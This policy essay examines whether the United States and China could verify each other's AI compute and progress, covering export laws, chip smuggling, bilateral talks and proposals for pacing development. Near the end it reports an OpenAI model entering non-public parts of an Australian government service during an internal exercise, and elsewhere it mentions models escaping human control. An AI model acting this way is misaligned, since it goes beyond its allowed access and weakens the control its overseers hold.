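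China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law widened the law's scope to include documents and data that bear on national security and interests, without defining those terms. A month before the revision, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group and detained five of its staff. Mintz is an American firm that investigates companies for investors, which is similar to the work foreign AI auditors would do.

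On October 16, 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). It would exempt anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and websites, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under these rules, a developer could probably publish its total compute, but might need permission to show a foreign auditor the records behind it.

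No contract between developers could offset the state's influence over Chinese companies, either. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. AsiaOne reports that in July 2026 officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A promise from one of these companies would not be very reliable unless Beijing approved it, but Beijing's approval could make it much more so, because the government could stop a company quickly.

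The number of chips a developer holds may be the hardest figure to obtain. In November, the South Korean broadcaster YTN, citing Reuters and The Information, reported that one network had supplied Chinese companies with at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia's AI chips (cited in EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). At $40,000 each, that would be almost 190,000 chips. A buyer that declared chips obtained despite export controls could expose its suppliers to prosecution and lose its next delivery. It could declare a total without naming types or sources, but an auditor would then have no supplier's records to check it against.

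### Copied answers and published weights

American developers also accuse Chinese ones of copying through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It is hard to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. If the share is large, an American slowdown would also slow China, and the American lead would last longer than the simple arithmetic implies.

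The dispute makes companies reluctant to let foreigners test their models, since testing and distillation both involve asking a model many questions. But distillation requires far more answers than a safety test, which might need thousands. A developer could therefore limit the tester to a number of answers too small to be useful for distillation.

Chinese developers already reveal some things that their American rivals keep secret. Anyone can run a downloadable model on private tests, measure its training loss and count its parameters. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model also gave enough detail to estimate the size of the training run. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours, so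 each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second. That is about a sixth of the chip's rated 8-bit peak, which is plausible.

The two figures are consistent, but DeepSeek said they exclude its earlier research and experiments. Published weights are similarly incomplete, since they reveal a finished model but almost nothing about the work on the next one. This openness may not last. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported in July that people in the industry had warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls.

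### The official talks

The first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi each affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither made his statement conditional on the other's, and they did not agree on a way to check compliance.

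Presidents Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. On September 20, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent told reporters it was very important for the two leading AI powers to go "from opaque to more transparency" with each other. The United States excluded controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject China most wanted to reopen.

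During Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They published nearly identical statements, though the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Bessent later said he expected the two sides to compare how they review advanced models before deployment.

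By November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They had promised another exchange that month but hadn't announced a separate date. The channel could carry a warning about an escaped model but wasn't designed to carry compute figures, and no published part of the agreement concerns the pace of development.

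### Scientists, companies and the Chinese response

Scientists have gone further than officials. Since 2023, Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that such groups could safely work together on verification methods and shared protocols. Both would help with mutual disclosure without anyone having to reveal a model.

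The Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed domestic commitments on testing, security and transparency. Neither document requires companies to disclose their compute or how fast they are advancing. Chinese regulators also have a mandatory system for registering and testing models, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls part of the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulation. The tests have mostly concerned the content models generate, but Beijing could use the office that runs the system to collect other figures.

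Chinese reactions to the 2026 calls for a slowdown have combined concern about the danger with suspicion of those making them. A centre at Fudan University pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days before its June essay (*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026)). Xi said at the September summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). China's ministries cited the risk of AI escaping control as one reason for their draft export rules.

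Chinese developers have kept releasing models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 six weeks after Anthropic's essay, and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the month Amodei called for pacing. None of the leading Chinese companies appears to have matched Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down.

### Four possible channels

| Channel | What it could carry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government to government | Incidents now, and any agreed figure later | Either side can suspend it over an unrelated dispute |
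| Parallel public reports | Compute shares, test scores and safety results | Nobody from the other country checks them |
| A neutral body in a third country | Sealed figures, released to both sides together | Both countries' export laws could cover the evidence |
| Monitoring from outside, without consent | Large data centres, chip sales and released models | It can't show what the chips are computing |

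Governments have the authority to make companies comply, but talks between the United States and China depend on their wider relationship. China's commerce ministry said the September dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). A quarrel over tariffs could therefore interrupt the dialogue, much as the war in Ukraine ended the exchange of nuclear data under New START.

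Parallel reports face the fewest legal obstacles. China's draft rules exempt published technology, and US export rules generally do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander favour a parallel approach to safety practices, in which both sides share what they have learned but neither makes its restraint depend on the other's. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents. These are sensible ways to begin, but they leave out the condition that makes disclosure mutual. A developer that will slow down only if its rival does would learn something from the rival's reports, but it would have no promise to rely on.

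A neutral body, perhaps in Singapore or Switzerland, could release both sides' figures together, as a shared evaluator could for American companies, so neither side would have to go first. Checking the figures would be much harder, because inspectors would have to see records in both countries and the two governments would have to agree on the inspectors. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that the two countries already disagree about the role of bodies such as the United Nations.

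The American and Chinese governments have solved a similar problem once. For over a decade, China refused to let the US audit regulator inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress passed a law under which those companies could be removed from American exchanges if China kept refusing. The governments reached a deal in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading audit files.

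China gave way because its companies wanted something the United States could withhold. In AI the obvious equivalent is advanced chips, but American negotiators have kept those out of the talks. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Offering China more chips in return for a slowdown could defeat the slowdown's purpose, unless inspectors could confirm where the chips went and how they were used. But it isn't clear what else the United States would offer.

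Outside monitoring needs no agreement and could warn of a major build-up, but it couldn't confirm that a laboratory had slowed its research. Talks can supplement it. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can also read that assessment, which gives them a reason to disclose less in talks.

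### Amodei's ladder

In September Amodei set out several levels of agreement with China and other authoritarian governments, which ABC News lists from easiest to hardest. Each needs more disclosure than the one before:

1. **Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses,** such as making biological weapons or letting users make them. Each side could test the other's released models, so it would need few secrets.
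2. **Test models before release** for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. Testers would need access to unreleased models, and would have to know which models existed.
3. **Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Each side would need to know how fast the other's internal models were improving and how much of the research they were doing.

Disclosure at the third level has nearly all the difficulties of disclosure among American companies, and the two governments also spy on each other. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each country its deterrent.

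The comparison with the missile treaties works better for the United States than for China, because those treaties gave both sides the same limits, while a limit on how fast models improve would preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose the best American model scores 186 on a shared index and the best Chinese one scores 176. If both countries may gain four points a year, the United States stays ten points ahead for as long as the limit lasts. If both must stop at 190, the United States gets there first and China can catch up. China would therefore have good reason to prefer a ceiling, while American officials would have good reason to prefer a speed limit.

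Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose going beyond the top of Amodei's ladder. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances and keep current, safe applications available. Their draft would stop the Americans while they were still ahead, so it raises the same question about who keeps the lead.

### Whether China would refuse, cheat or join

Those who expect China to refuse can point to its incentives, since it is catching up and a slowdown could lock it into second place. Its government could also hide chips and silence the people who knew about them. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event covered by China Daily that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He cited the two countries' different views of the risks and a lack of the data such negotiations need.

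The United States and China arguably share an interest in slowing down, because an AI system out of human control would threaten the Communist Party as well as everyone else. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos also worried Beijing because of what such models could do in cyberattacks. China is behind, so it gains if the United States slows down. The Center for American Progress argued before the September summit that the two countries could together create the time needed for safety work.

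The two views predict different behaviour:

| | If China would refuse or cheat | If China shares the interest |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | It carries only news that is already public | Beijing reports an embarrassing incident before others find it |
| Chip stocks | China won't count them, or demands an end to export controls first | China lets inspectors into some declared data centres |
| Unreleased models | China keeps them from foreigners while its own developers use them freely | Regulators also limit their use in research at home |
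| An American slowdown | Chinese developers speed up to take the lead | Regulators impose comparable limits |

The evidence so far doesn't settle the matter. China's draft export rules fit its stated worry about losing control of AI, but they restrict only what leaves the country, not what Chinese laboratories do with their own models. Xi's remarks about human control didn't require him to give anything up. But the United States hasn't slowed down or offered China a reciprocal limit, so nobody has seen how Beijing would respond.

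Both views could be right. A government can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still cheat if it expects not to be caught, as in the prisoner's dilemma. China has the same doubts about the United States, whose president opposes slowing AI and whose security agencies use the models in question.

The incident channel is the easiest place to look for an answer. OpenAI has disclosed that during an internal exercise in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If an American model got into a Chinese computer system in a similar way, or a Chinese model got into an American one, the government responsible would have to decide whether to report it before the other side found out.
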